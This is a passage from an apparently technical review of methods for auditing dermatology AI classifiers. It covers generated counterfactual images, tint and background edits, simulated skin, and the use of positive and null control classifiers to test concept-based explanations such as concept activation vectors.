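How often a change appears does not measure how strongly it affects the score. Suppose that removing hair raises a classifier's logit by 0.2 and adding a blue-white veil raises it by 3. If the generator removes hair in 40 of 100 pairs and adds a veil in 10, hair will appear four times as important, although the veil has 15 times the effect. Frequency also depends on how many lesions an attribute could apply to, how easily the generator can produce it and how readily a dermatologist notices it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of a change but noted it at different rates.

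DeGrave warns that generators of this type have difficulty making large changes of shape, so they may leave a lesion's size unchanged even if it affects the score. The same limit could explain why asymmetry, which Reimers and colleagues concluded that melanoma networks use, does not appear in either list of attributes that the dermatologists recorded. It is also possible that the classifiers in this audit do not use asymmetry, and counterfactuals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

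Rare artefacts pose a similar problem. If few of the training images contain coloured patches or stitches, the generator may not learn to add or remove them. If patches don't appear in the findings, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignores them. An auditor who suspects that patches affect the classifier should still test this by pasting them into images.

Several attributes usually change together, and the audit did not test them one at a time. DeGrave and colleagues argue that their method supports concluding that each attribute differing within a pair affects the classifier's score. The red-dot test supports this for cues that the generator can easily leave unchanged, but the argument is weaker for features that tend to occur together within a lesion. In Rahman and colleagues' generator, increasing irregular pigmentation changed a separate model's measure of blue-white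 veil more than its measure of pigmentation. This shows that a realistic image can contain unintended changes, although their generator works differently, so the result does not establish that the earlier one had the same fault.

The dermatologists could also report only what they noticed and could put into words. Free text helped because it did not restrict them to a checklist. But a faint pattern in the camera's noise, for instance, might change a classifier's score without either of them seeing it.

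### Looking for signals that people do not recognise

Researchers in the same laboratory later looked for such signals in predicting a patient's sex from a dermoscopic image, a task doctors do not normally attempt. Other groups had already shown that networks can predict sex from photographs of the retina and race from X-rays, though nobody could fully explain how. The networks may use image features that people cannot recognise.

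The researchers trained vision transformers on 45,924 images from the ISIC archive and tested them on 23,461 images from other clinics. The networks could often distinguish men's skin from women's, with an average AUC of 0.78 over five training runs.

To find out how, the researchers sorted the images into 20 groups by visual similarity. They then compared the group with the highest proportion of predicted men with the group that had the highest proportion of predicted women. The obvious difference was hair, which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, also named when given both groups. The researchers retrained the network on images selected so that hair was equally common in both sexes, and repeated the comparison. This time the difference was stickers, which staff place on the skin to mark a lesion.

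They also generated 1,000 pairs of counterfactual images, each with one version that the network classed as female and one that it classed as male. They started from random artificial lesions rather than real photographs, and adjusted the generator's input until the score passed 0.95 or fell below 0.05. About 60% of the starting points failed to produce a usable pair. Together with the earlier comparisons, the pairs suggested seven signals to test: age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel.

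The researchers then measured how much each signal contributed, which the 2023 audit had not done. They gave the test images different weights so that a signal, such as hair, was equally common among men and women, and calculated the AUC again. The share of performance that the signal explains is

(AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

Hair explained about 37%, equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to roughly 0.68. All seven signals together explained about 44%, equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.66. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained one, so the networks could have learned to use stickers without this test detecting it.

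More than half of the performance remains unexplained. It could come from features that people do not recognise, or from something more ordinary. Body site was not among the seven signals, and doctors may photograph lesions in different places on men and women. The labels for hair and the other visible signals came from networks trained on 1,000 hand-labelled images, and any labelling mistakes would leave part of a signal's effect in place. The 37% for hair could also be too high, because balancing the images for hair partly balances anything that tends to occur with it.

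The study also tested whether a network's ability to detect sex could harm a melanoma classifier. The researchers selected training images in which the odds of melanoma were half as high for women as for men, and test images from other clinics in which they were twice as high. The AUC was 6% lower than when sex and melanoma were unrelated in both sets. It fell much further with stronger links, and furthest with a perfect link. On data resembling the training images, performance stayed high or improved, so an internal test would not have revealed the problem.

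Such reversals can happen in practice. Among the sources that make up the ISIC archive, the odds of melanoma for women ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 times those for men. The odds ratio between skin tones may also vary by source, because clinics differ in which patients they see and which lesions they photograph. Repeating the experiment for skin tone would require reliable skin tone labels for thousands of images, including many of dark skin, which the archive does not have.

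## Changing only the colour or only the surrounding skin

A generated image can suggest that a classifier responds to pink or dark skin, but other features may have changed in it too. An auditor can check such a suggestion with a controlled edit, which changes one property of a real image by a fixed rule and leaves the rest alone. The result is the change in score:

effect = score of the edited image − score of the original

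Suppose an auditor adds the same pink tint to four images, and their scores go from 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.80 to 0.25, 0.38, 0.47 and 0.76. The average effect is about −0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, only the third image's verdict changes. The auditor should report both the average effect and the share of verdicts that change, because the average can be small even when a few scores change a lot.

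Researchers made edits of this kind when they pasted scale bars and coloured patches into images. Skin colour is harder to edit because each pixel's colour depends on the skin, the light and the camera.

A generator gives the auditor less control. When Rahman and colleagues increased irregular pigmentation in their generated images, blue-white veil increased too. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) describes a generator that makes melanoma images for each Fitzpatrick type. The images did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI, so a change in a classifier's score between types might have little to do with skin tone.

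*CAMEO* (September 2026), by Youssef Attia and Debasmita Mukherjee, adds that a generator would have to learn what lesions look like on dark skin from very few images. The generator could also alter a lesion's border or pigment network unnoticed, so that the original diagnosis no longer matched the image. A fixed edit avoids these problems, but it tests only the changes the auditor thought of, and it may produce an image that no camera would.

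### Tinting the whole image

DeGrave and colleagues used a controlled edit to check their finding about pink skin. They converted all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images to CIELUV, a standard colour space with one number for lightness and two for colour. Of the colour numbers, u\* runs roughly from green to red and v\* from blue to yellow. The researchers left the lightness alone and shifted the colour of every pixel by

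(20 cos θ, 20 sin θ)

where the angle θ sets the tint. At 0° the edit adds 20 to u\*, which makes the image redder, and at 180° it makes the image greener. They chose the distance of 20 by eye, so that the tint was visible but still plausible, and ran all five classifiers on the results.

Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores and raised Scanoma's, as the generated images had suggested. The largest change for any classifier was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A fall of that size would take a lesion from 0.60 to 0.43, changing its classification from malignant to benign at a threshold of 0.5.

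The dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, not DeepDerm, so how often a change appeared poorly predicted its effect. Because the tint covered both the lesion and the skin, the edit confirms that the classifiers respond to the colour of the whole image, but not that they respond to the background in particular.

Cameras make similar changes automatically. Under a yellowish lamp, the sensor records white paper as yellow, so the camera's software estimates the colour of the light and rescales the red, green and blue values to cancel it. This correction, called white balance, is difficult in a close-up of skin, where there may be nothing white in the frame.

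One simple method of correcting for the colour of the light assumes that the average colour of any picture is grey. Kalb and colleagues, who tested a skin tone estimator that uses this method, list the assumption as a limitation. If a close-up of light skin has average red, green and blue values of 180, 140 and 120, the software makes the average grey by multiplying red by 0.81 and blue by 1.22. For brown skin under the same light, with averages of 120, 80 and 60, it multiplies red by 0.72 and blue by 1.44, which is a stronger correction. Modern phones use more elaborate methods, but any method whose estimate of the light's colour is affected by skin colour can make errors that depend on skin tone. A classifier that responds to tint would then treat patients with different skin tones differently, even if it did not respond to skin tone itself.

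White balance can also differ between phones. No single adjustment would suit every classifier, because a pinker picture lowers DeepDerm's score and raises Scanoma's. An auditor should therefore photograph the same lesions with the phones that patients use and repeat the test over the range of tints those phones produce. A grey card beside the lesion lets staff correct the tint exactly, but they should crop the card out afterwards, since classifiers have already used colour charts in the ISIC images as a shortcut.

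### Repainting the skin around a lesion

Attia and Mukherjee changed only the skin around the lesion. They trained a network to separate melanomas from other lesions in HAM10000, using 774 images of each. To locate each lesion, they averaged two kinds of saliency map from this network, after blanking the corner where rulers often appear. They copied the lesion pixel for pixel and painted the rest of the image with artificial skin in one of six tones, from Fitzpatrick type I to type VI. They gave the painted skin a faint texture and blurred the edge where it met the lesion.

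The test used 150 lesions in each of the six tones, giving 900 pairs of lesion and tone. The network's classification changed in 19.8% of the pairs. One harmless lesion's score rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when only the background was darkened.

The researchers then trained a new network on the same 1,548 images together with repainted versions of them. They repainted both melanomas and other lesions so that the network could not use artificial skin as a clue to the diagnosis. The table compares the two networks with a third, which they trained on all 6,998 available images without repainting any. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies.

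| Test | Balanced images | Balanced and repainted images | All images, none repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, of 900 pairs | 19.8% (about 178) | 5.4% (about 49) | Not reported |
| Average spread of a lesion's scores across the six tones | 0.250 | 0.123 | Not reported |
| Accuracy on 342 ordinary test images | 84.8% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy on 100 real images of dark skin | 64% | 66% | 82% |
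| Accuracy on the 63 of these most like the training images | 81.0% | 79.4% | 85.7% |
| AUC on those 63 | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.861 |
| Accuracy on the other 37 | 35% | 43% | 76% |

Retraining cut the changed verdicts by almost three-quarters and barely worsened performance on ordinary images. But the test favours the retrained network, which had been trained on the same kind of painted skin. The masks were also poor. On 2,332 images with outlines approved by dermatologists, the overlap between mask and outline averaged only 42% of the total area covered by either. Some edits must have painted over part of the lesion or left a ring of the original skin around it, so some of the 178 changed verdicts may have nothing to do with skin tone. An auditor can estimate how many by repainting each background in its original tone, because any verdict that then changes does so because of the editing.

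The flip rate also combines all six tones and flips in both directions. It measures how much the verdict depends on the surrounding skin, but not whether dark surrounding skin usually shifts it towards melanoma, and the lesion that went from 0.46 to 0.90 is only a single example.

### Real images of dark skin

Retraining produced two more correct answers on the 100 real images of dark skin, half of them melanomas. The network trained on all the images classified 16 more correctly than the retrained network, although its training included no repainted backgrounds and it did worst of the three on ordinary test images. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its larger training set happened to cover a wider range of images. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

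The researchers also measured how closely the internal values for each image resembled those for the training images. They argue that it is unfair to blame a network for failing on the 37 images whose values did not resemble them. This may be reasonable when comparing training methods, but it is the wrong standard for an audit, because those 37 patients would still get a score. Both networks trained on the balanced images did no better than chance on these 37 images. Even on the 63 images that did resemble the training images, the retrained network ranked lesions worse than the network it was meant to improve.

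It is also unclear how dark the skin in these images is. An earlier count of dermoscopic images in the ISIC archive found none with a recorded skin type of V or VI.

A further control helps explain why results on the swap test differ from those on real images. The researchers trained another network on random backgrounds that did not follow the Fitzpatrick tones. On 342 test images with swapped backgrounds, it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the network trained on skin tones, so realistic tones were not needed to pass the test. Both networks had learned to give less weight to whatever surrounded the lesion, which a network can do without learning anything about lesions on dark skin.

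Not every background works. An earlier version with a single flat background colour scored 78.7% on ordinary images but 56.4% on swapped ones, probably because the flat colour became a new shortcut.

A classifier that gave every lesion a score of 0.3 would pass any swap test but miss every cancer. Even a useful classifier can pass and still fail patients with dark skin, because the test puts lesions taken mostly from light-skinned patients onto a dark background. In a real patient with dark skin, the pigment above and around the lesion also changes how the lesion looks. Cancers in these patients are also more likely to be on a palm or sole, where the warning signs are different.

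A changed score is not always a fault. Under the ABCD rule, white is assessed relative to the adjacent skin, so a classifier that applied the rule correctly would sometimes have to change its score when the background changed.

### Simulated skin

Painting a background changes only the colour of pixels, whereas *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) simulates the skin itself. The researchers, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), built a three-dimensional model with layers of tissue, blood vessels, hair and a lesion that grows from a single cell. A program then simulates light as it enters the skin, scatters, is partly absorbed by pigment and blood, and returns to a camera 1.5 cm above the surface.

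Skin tone in this model depends on the melanosome fraction, the share of the outer skin layer occupied by pigment granules called melanosomes. Researchers can raise this fraction without changing the lesion's shape or the lighting, which is impossible with a patient. They can also change the amount of blood, the hair, the lighting or the lesion's irregularity.

The FDA team used the model to test segmentation, the task of drawing the lesion's outline. They trained networks on real dermoscopic images and ran them on simulated ones, including 9,075 in which they varied the melanosome fraction. The outlines got worse with darker skin, more blood and irregular lesions, and slightly worse with hair.

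Outlines were also better on lighter skin in real images. That comparison relied on ITA, so poor lighting could have produced the trend. The simulation is better evidence that pigment itself makes a lesion harder to outline, because it sets pigment and lighting separately.

Simulated images are also useful for checking methods of recording skin tone. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested four kinds of colour measurement on simulated images and defined the correct skin type by the melanosome fraction. The correct skin type therefore stays the same when the lighting changes, unlike one computed from pixels.

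An auditor could run a cancer classifier on the same simulated lesion at ten melanosome fractions and plot the score. The plot would show whether pigment alone changes the score. It would not show whether the classifier misses more cancers, because the simulated lesions do not represent any particular disease and so have no correct diagnosis to compare the score with. The segmentation networks also did worse on simulated images than on real ones, which suggests that the simulation still differs from real skin in ways that affect a network.

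### Why edited images and patients seem to disagree

In the generated clinical images, darker background skin was associated with malignant predictions, and the prediction for the lesion in *CAMEO* shifted in the same direction. If classifiers behaved this way on real patients, they would flag more lesions on dark skin, catching more cancers but also raising more false alarms. In the DDI study, Daneshjou and colleagues found the opposite for ModelDerm and DeepDerm, which flagged fewer lesions on dark skin, both malignant and benign. DeepDerm was the same network in both studies, so a difference between classifiers cannot explain why its results differed.

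Other patient results are closer to what the edited images would suggest. In the clinic study by Weir and colleagues, ADAE gave higher scores to harmless lesions on the darkest skin, though that group had only 38 lesions. In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), 89.7% of the lesions that one network flagged on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 48.4% on darker skin. The network's sensitivity fell much less, from 88.6% to 78.9%, and that drop could be due to chance.

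The drop from 89.7% to 48.4% suggests many more false alarms on dark skin, but this measure, called precision, also depends on how common cancer is among the images. A classifier that flags 88.6% of cancers and 10.2% of benign lesions has a precision of about 90% if half the lesions are malignant. The same classifier has a precision of 49% if only a tenth are malignant.

The two kinds of result can both be correct because an edit changes only the background, whereas a comparison of patients changes the lesion as well. Suppose a cancer on light skin has a logit of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. Darkening the background adds 0.4 to the logit and raises the score to 0.77. In a patient with dark skin, the same kind of cancer might have fewer visible warning signs, so that the lesion contributes −0.6 instead of 0.8. With the same 0.4 from the background, the logit is −0.2 and the score is 0.45.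 At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss this cancer even though the dark background raised its score.

Low contrast is one possible reason for fewer visible signs. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* tested three segmentation networks on two dermoscopic datasets. It measured contrast as the distance between the distributions of ITA values in the lesion and in the surrounding skin. If every part of a lesion were 30° darker than the skin, the distance would be 30°. Low contrast was associated with larger errors in all three networks. Overall skin tone correlated only weakly with accuracy (mostly below 0.2), but the datasets contain very little dark skin.

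Together with the simulated skin, this is fair evidence that low contrast makes lesions harder to outline. It is unproven whether low contrast also lowers a cancer score. In the *CAMEO* example, painting a dark background around a brown lesion reduced contrast too, but the score went up. The generated images may have avoided low contrast, because their malignant versions usually had darker lesions as well as darker skin.

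Lighting is a better explanation for the effects of the edits than for the missed cancers. A classifier may process a light-skinned patient's photograph with a darkened background as an underexposed picture rather than as dark skin, because its training data included underexposed pictures but hardly any dark skin. Kalb and colleagues found dark pictures of lighter skin in the ISIC data. If clinics that took darker pictures also supplied more melanomas, a classifier could have learned to associate dim pictures with melanoma. But bad lighting probably did not cause many of the missed cancers in the DDI study, where photograph quality was similar for light and dark skin.

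With a fixed threshold, a small fall in scores leads to missed cancers. DeepDerm's results seem to partly reflect such a fall, since its false alarms dropped along with its sensitivity. But the threshold was the same for everyone, so it cannot explain why scores were lower on dark skin when the edits suggest they should be higher. It also cannot explain DeepDerm's lower AUC on dark skin, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

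Unfamiliar images could explain both the lower scores and the poorer ranking. Most of the DDI cancers on dark skin were uncommon diseases, and DeepDerm had trained mostly on images of white patients. A network trained without examples of a disease has not learned to score it as malignant. The *CAMEO* networks trained on balanced images similarly made most of their errors on the 37 images least like their training data.

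The dermatologists in the DDI study also flagged fewer lesions of both kinds on dark skin, which suggests the lesions themselves were part of the difficulty. But DeepDerm also missed most of the common cancers on dark skin, so rare diseases are not the whole explanation. Of the four explanations, the evidence best supports unfamiliar images as the reason for the missed cancers and lighting as the reason for the response to darkened backgrounds.

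An auditor could separate these causes by photographing each lesion at several exposures, in patients with dark and light skin, and measuring each patient's skin tone with a colorimeter. If scores rose as the pictures got dimmer, whatever the patient's skin tone, the classifier would be responding to exposure. If scores differed between patients with dark and light skin at the correct exposure, the auditor could compare lesions with the same diagnosis and similar contrast to see how much of the difference remained.

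## Testing the audit on classifiers whose answer is known

Two audit methods can produce different results for the same classifier. Rahman and colleagues found that blood vessels ranked first when they looked for associations in real images, but pigmentation ranked first when they varied the features in generated images. A dermatologist could believe either result, because both features are on the seven-point checklist.

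Nobody knows for certain which features a melanoma classifier uses, so an auditor can't check the audit's findings directly. The auditor can first test the audit on classifiers trained so that the correct findings are known. A positive control is a classifier trained to detect one known feature, which the audit should identify. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so it has learned nothing about melanoma, and any feature the audit reports for it is a false alarm.

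### Plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from AI research, in which saliency maps, probes and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends also running every analysis on a network with random weights, and believing only findings that stand out from that network's results.

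Shuffled labels are a harder test than random weights, because the network is still trained. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although they did no better than chance on new images. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many saliency methods still produced sensible-looking maps for these networks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found reports of this test only for methods that score the importance of parts of the input, such as pixels.

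Audits based on medical concepts have had less testing. Lucieri and colleagues compared their concept activation vectors with 50 vectors made from random labels, which guards against one kind of chance result. But they had no classifier known to use a particular concept, so they could not check whether their method would detect that concept.

### An image generator with seven knobs

Rahman and colleagues built their audit around a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Seven numbers between 0 and 1 steer the generator, one for each feature on the seven-point checklist. The researchers call them knobs. To test a classifier, they turned one knob from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six and the starting noise the same, and ran the classifier on the resulting images. The effect of the knob is

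effect = average of (logit at 1 − logit at 0)

If turning the pigmentation knob raises the logit from −1.4 to 1.7, for example, the lesion's score rises from 0.20 to 0.85.

They repeated this from 128 starting points, half with knob settings taken from real benign lesions and half from real melanomas. They also used two artificial extremes, a typical benign profile and a typical melanoma profile. These gave less realistic images and counted only towards the pass rules described below.

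The researchers trained the generator on ISIC 2020, a set of 33,126 dermoscopic images that includes 584 melanomas. ISIC 2020 has no labels for the checklist features, so they trained a labelling model on the expert annotations in Derm7pt and used it to label the ISIC images. They trained a second model, the checking model, on the same annotations to measure how each knob changed the generated images.

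Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first test images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. This happened because the average red, green and blue values of the starting noise varied by chance from one image to the next, and this variation carried through to the finished images. The researchers corrected it by setting those averages so that each image would match a colour drawn from real lesions, which reduced the share of outliers to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

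Without this correction, the audit could have counted a response to colour as a response to a medical feature. Changing only the colour target moved the classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, as much as some of the knobs did.

### What the knobs changed

As a basic check, each knob should raise the reading for its own feature more than any other knob does. Four of the seven knobs passed, those for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures. The knobs for blue-white veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed.

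Even the four knobs that passed changed other features. The researchers measured these effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the readings vary among real images. The pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation reading by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised streaks by the same amount and blue-white veil by 7.2. It still passed because no other knob raised pigmentation more. The regression knob raised veil by 2.2, and the blood vessel knob lowered pigment network by 1.1.

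The veil figure may look worse than it is. Veil is very rare in ISIC 2020, so its readings probably vary little between real images, and a small rise would amount to many standard deviations. The checking model could also be reacting to something that accompanies a veil rather than the veil itself. *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs* (2026), a study of generated chest scans, found this kind of error in a model that reported an enlarged heart too often when there was fluid around the lungs. That study measured heart volume instead, but a veil has no such simple measurement.

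Because of these side effects, a classifier's response to a knob could be due to anything the knob changes. That response alone does not justify reporting that the classifier "uses pigmentation".

### Positive controls that failed, and why

Rahman and colleagues wrote a pass rule into their code before the first run. For a positive control to pass, its own feature had to have the largest positive and statistically significant effect in at least three of the four sets of starting settings (the two realistic ones and the two extremes).

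Each of the first two positive controls was a network trained to tell images in the top quarter for a feature from images in the bottom quarter. The pigmentation control passed in all four sets of settings, but the blue-white veil control failed in all four, so the audit was not valid by its own rule.

The control was largely at fault. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more, so most lesions in the top quarter had no clear veil. The two groups hardly differed in veil, but the top quarter had more blood vessels and less pigment network, and the classifier had probably learned those differences instead. In the audit, the blood vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised the classifier's logit by 4.9, while the veil knob raised it by only 1.2. The generator may also have contributed to the failure, because the veil knob was one of the three that had failed the basic check.

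The researchers then built better controls from matched pairs. For each image with a high label for a feature such as pigment network, they looked for one with a low label, the same diagnosis and similar labels for the other six features. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn little except the intended feature. They trained four classifiers for each of the four features with a working knob.

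These pairs still relied on the labelling model, which had also supplied the generator's labels. If that model mislabelled dark hair as streaks, for instance, the knob and the positive control would contain the same error and the audit would still pass. The researchers therefore made a second set of pairs with labels from the checking model.

| Positive controls | Difference in the intended feature (standard deviations) | Difference in other features | Controls passed |
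|---|---|---|---|
| Veil, top and bottom quarters | 0.33 | 1.22 for blood vessels, 1.12 for pigment network | 0 of 1 |
| Matched pairs, labelling model | 2.14–4.17 | At most 0.158 | 16 of 16 |
| Matched pairs, checking model | 2.31–2.99 | At most 0.140 | 12 of 12 |

The second set covers only three features because 37 pairs were available for regression structures, and the researchers had set a minimum of 50. The four networks for each feature share the same training pairs, so 12 out of 12 is closer to three independent successes than to twelve. The two labelling methods are not fully independent either, because both models learned from the same Derm7pt images. When the researchers checked each set of pairs with the other model's labels, some features that were meant to be matched differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. But the two sets had different leftover imbalances and the audit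 passed with both, so an imbalance is less likely to explain the result.

### How concept activation vectors did

Rahman and colleagues also tried concept activation vectors, which represent a feature as a direction in a network's internal values, on the first 16 matched controls. The method identified the right feature for 11. It failed on all four vision transformers and on one of the convolutional networks trained to detect pigmentation. The version in the software library Captum, run with default settings, failed on all three matched controls they tried.

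Yet the researchers' own version had passed the flawed veil control. Its example images for "veil" were chosen using the same unreliable labels as the control's training images, so both sets contained the same mixture of blood vessels and missing pigment network. A method can therefore pass a flawed control when its example images contain the same labelling errors.

Part of the weakness comes from the choice of layer. In common convolutional networks, the last layers are followed only by an average and a weighted sum, so the gradient there is the same for every image and a single run's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score can switch between the two when the random comparison images change. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), moving along the vector changes the logit at a rate of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 for every image, and the score is 1. If another set of comparison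 images turned the vector by about 21° to (0.28, 0.96), the rate would be 0.14 − 0.19 = −0.05 and the score would be 0.

An auditor usually repeats the calculation and averages the scores. At a layer where the rate is the same for every image, each run scores either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.7 over 20 runs means that 14 of the 20 vectors gave a positive rate, not that the feature matters for 70% of melanomas. In earlier layers the rate can differ between images, so a single run can give a score between 0 and 1.

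Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that using ten times as many random comparison images makes the variance of the vector about ten times smaller. But the score often does not get steadier, because it counts only signs, and a tiny change in the vector's direction can flip the sign for images whose rate is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of comparison images in each.

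Averaging does not help if the vectors point in the wrong direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to some melanoma images so they could measure how the network's internal values changed when a timestamp appeared. The usual vectors differed from this true direction because the linear model behind them also uses unrelated signals that help separate the two groups of images. Subtracting the average values of images without the timestamp from those of images with it gave a more accurate direction. Rahman and colleagues did not test this alternative. It might have recovered more of their controls, but at the last layer its scores would still be 0 or 1.

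*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct warning for skin cancer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier with an AUC of 0.91, tested it with two sets of vectors for the Derm7pt features, and concluded that neither set could give meaningful scores. The scores still looked convincing, because atypical and irregular features pushed the classifier towards melanoma in many of its layers. For the first set, the comparison images were random, and the linear models behind the vectors were right only 50–65% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using comparison images that lacked the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector.

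In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found more generally that different example images lead to very different explanations of the same network. They also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

Newer methods avoid some of these problems. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* adds up the rates instead of counting how many are positive, so its scores do not collapse to 0 or 1. But it gets its concept labels from another AI model, and a vector learned from wrong labels will still represent the wrong concept.

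### What the null classifiers exposed

Rahman and colleagues started with a single null classifier. It would pass if its largest effect was less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for melanoma classifiers. It passed easily, with a largest effect of 0.091 logits against a typical 3.99, a ratio of 0.023.

That comparison was misleading because a network that has learned nothing tends to give every image nearly the same logit. On real images, the null classifier's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. The null classifier's effect of 0.091 was therefore about 0.76 standard deviations. When the researchers scaled every classifier's effect by its own standard deviation, the ratio rose from 0.023 to 0.47, nearly twice the limit.

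They then trained 17 more null classifiers and ran the audit on all 18. In 13% of the tests, a knob had a positive, statistically significant effect, although none of these networks had learned anything about melanoma. Eleven of the 18 responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob, as real melanoma classifiers did. Four would have passed as positive controls for pigmentation, and one as a control for pigment network.

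The significance test checks whether one network responds consistently across many generated images. A network with meaningless training can also respond consistently, because darkening a lesion changes many pixels, and almost any function of those pixels will change too. A small p-value therefore rules out chance differences between images as the explanation, but the response may still have nothing to do with diagnosis.

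The problem also occurs outside skin imaging. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adding chosen vectors to the internal values of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several cases, performance changed no more than it could have with random vectors.

To tell real effects from these false ones, Rahman and colleagues calculated a standardised margin:

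margin = (effect of the intended knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the logits

The invented figures below show why the raw effect is a poor guide.

| Classifier | Pigmentation knob | Largest other knob | Standard deviation of logits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control for pigmentation | +0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Null classifier | +0.09 | +0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
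| Classifier that responds to many features | +4.00 | +3.50 | 2.50 | 0.20 |

The third classifier has by far the largest raw effect, but its response to pigmentation hardly stands out from its other responses. The first has a small raw effect, but it is large relative to that classifier's scale and specific to pigmentation. Three of the real pigmentation controls resembled the first classifier. The knob raised their logits by only 0.3 to 0.9, but their margins were between 0.63 and 0.99.

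The margin separated all eight pigment network controls, all eight blood vessel controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls from every null classifier. For regression structures, the margin was close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.04. All four regression controls had passed the original rule, but the regression knob's effect barely differed from that of the next strongest knob, so the result of 16 out of 16 overstates how well the audit works for that feature. The researchers chose the margin after seeing the earlier results, so it still needs a test on new classifiers.

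### What held up in melanoma classifiers

The response to the pigmentation knob was the most robust finding. It was positive in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, averaging 3.12 logits, and in all six trained on HAM10000, averaging 4.01 logits.

The comparison with null classifiers provides weaker support. The six ISIC 2020 classifiers that the researchers compared had an average effect of 1.01 relative to the spread of their logits. The average for null classifiers was 0.23, but the highest 5% reached 0.88 or more. With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(18 + 1), or 0.053. Two more null classifiers would have brought this minimum below the usual threshold of 0.05.

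It is also unclear how much of the response is to pigmentation itself. From the measured changes in the images, the researchers estimated that the rise in veil explained only 3–18% of the effect, and that pigmentation and overall colour contributed about equally. Most of the variation in the logits remained unexplained. In 31 sweeps where pigmentation changed more than any other feature, the logit still rose by about 2, which suggests that the side effects are not the main cause.

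The other findings were weaker. The regression knob raised the logits of the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers by 2.17 on average, more than expected from the null classifiers. It raised those of the six HAM10000 classifiers by only 0.53 on average, and the effect was clearly above zero in just one of them. The blood vessel knob had a small positive effect in the ISIC 2020 group (0.29) and a negative one in the HAM10000 group (−1.08). The pigment network knob had almost no average effect in the ISIC 2020 group.

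### Why two methods that passed still disagree

The method based on associations in real images also identified the right feature in all 16 of the first matched controls, so the controls did not show which method to trust. They were too easy for this method because matching removes most of the feature overlap that can mislead it. Melanoma classifiers learn from ordinary images, where the features overlap.

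The generator has a different weakness. Its blood vessel knob also lowered other features that raise the melanoma score. When Rahman and colleagues separated these effects, the change in blood vessels alone raised the logits of the six ISIC 2020 classifiers by 0.40 to 1.25, and the changes in other features lowered them by 0.12 to 0.77. So these classifiers probably do respond to blood vessels, as the associations suggested, and the knob's side effects hid part of the response. The same analysis could not explain why the two methods disagreed about regression structures, and it recovered only two of the four regression controls.

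### Limits of the study

The generated images are only 128 × 128 pixels, which may be too coarse to show fine dots and thin blood vessels. The researchers trained their classifiers on images reduced to the same size, so the results may not apply to commercial products that use more detailed images. The classifiers were also poor at separating generated melanomas from generated benign lesions, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the ISIC 2020 classifiers on real images.

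The features were labelled by models rather than dermatologists. On 200 images from another hospital, the checking model barely distinguished an atypical pigment network from a typical one (AUC 0.58), although only the atypical kind counts towards melanoma on the checklist. It performed much better on veil, streaks and regression structures (AUC 0.84 to 0.92). No dermatologist examined the generated images to confirm what had changed, whereas two did in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues.

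The HAM10000 classifiers were trained on different images, but the audit used the same generator for them, so any fault in the generator could affect both sets of results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the result of such a test can depend on the task, so an auditor who moves from dermoscopic to clinical images would also need new controls.

### Checks for any concept audit

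1. Write down what would count as a pass before running the audit, and report failures.
2. Train a positive control for each feature the audit will report, using pairs of images matched on diagnosis and on the other features. Check the matching with labels from a second source.
3. Train at least 20 null classifiers with the same design as the classifier under audit, and run the whole audit on each.
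4. Divide every effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits, and report how far it exceeds the next largest effect.
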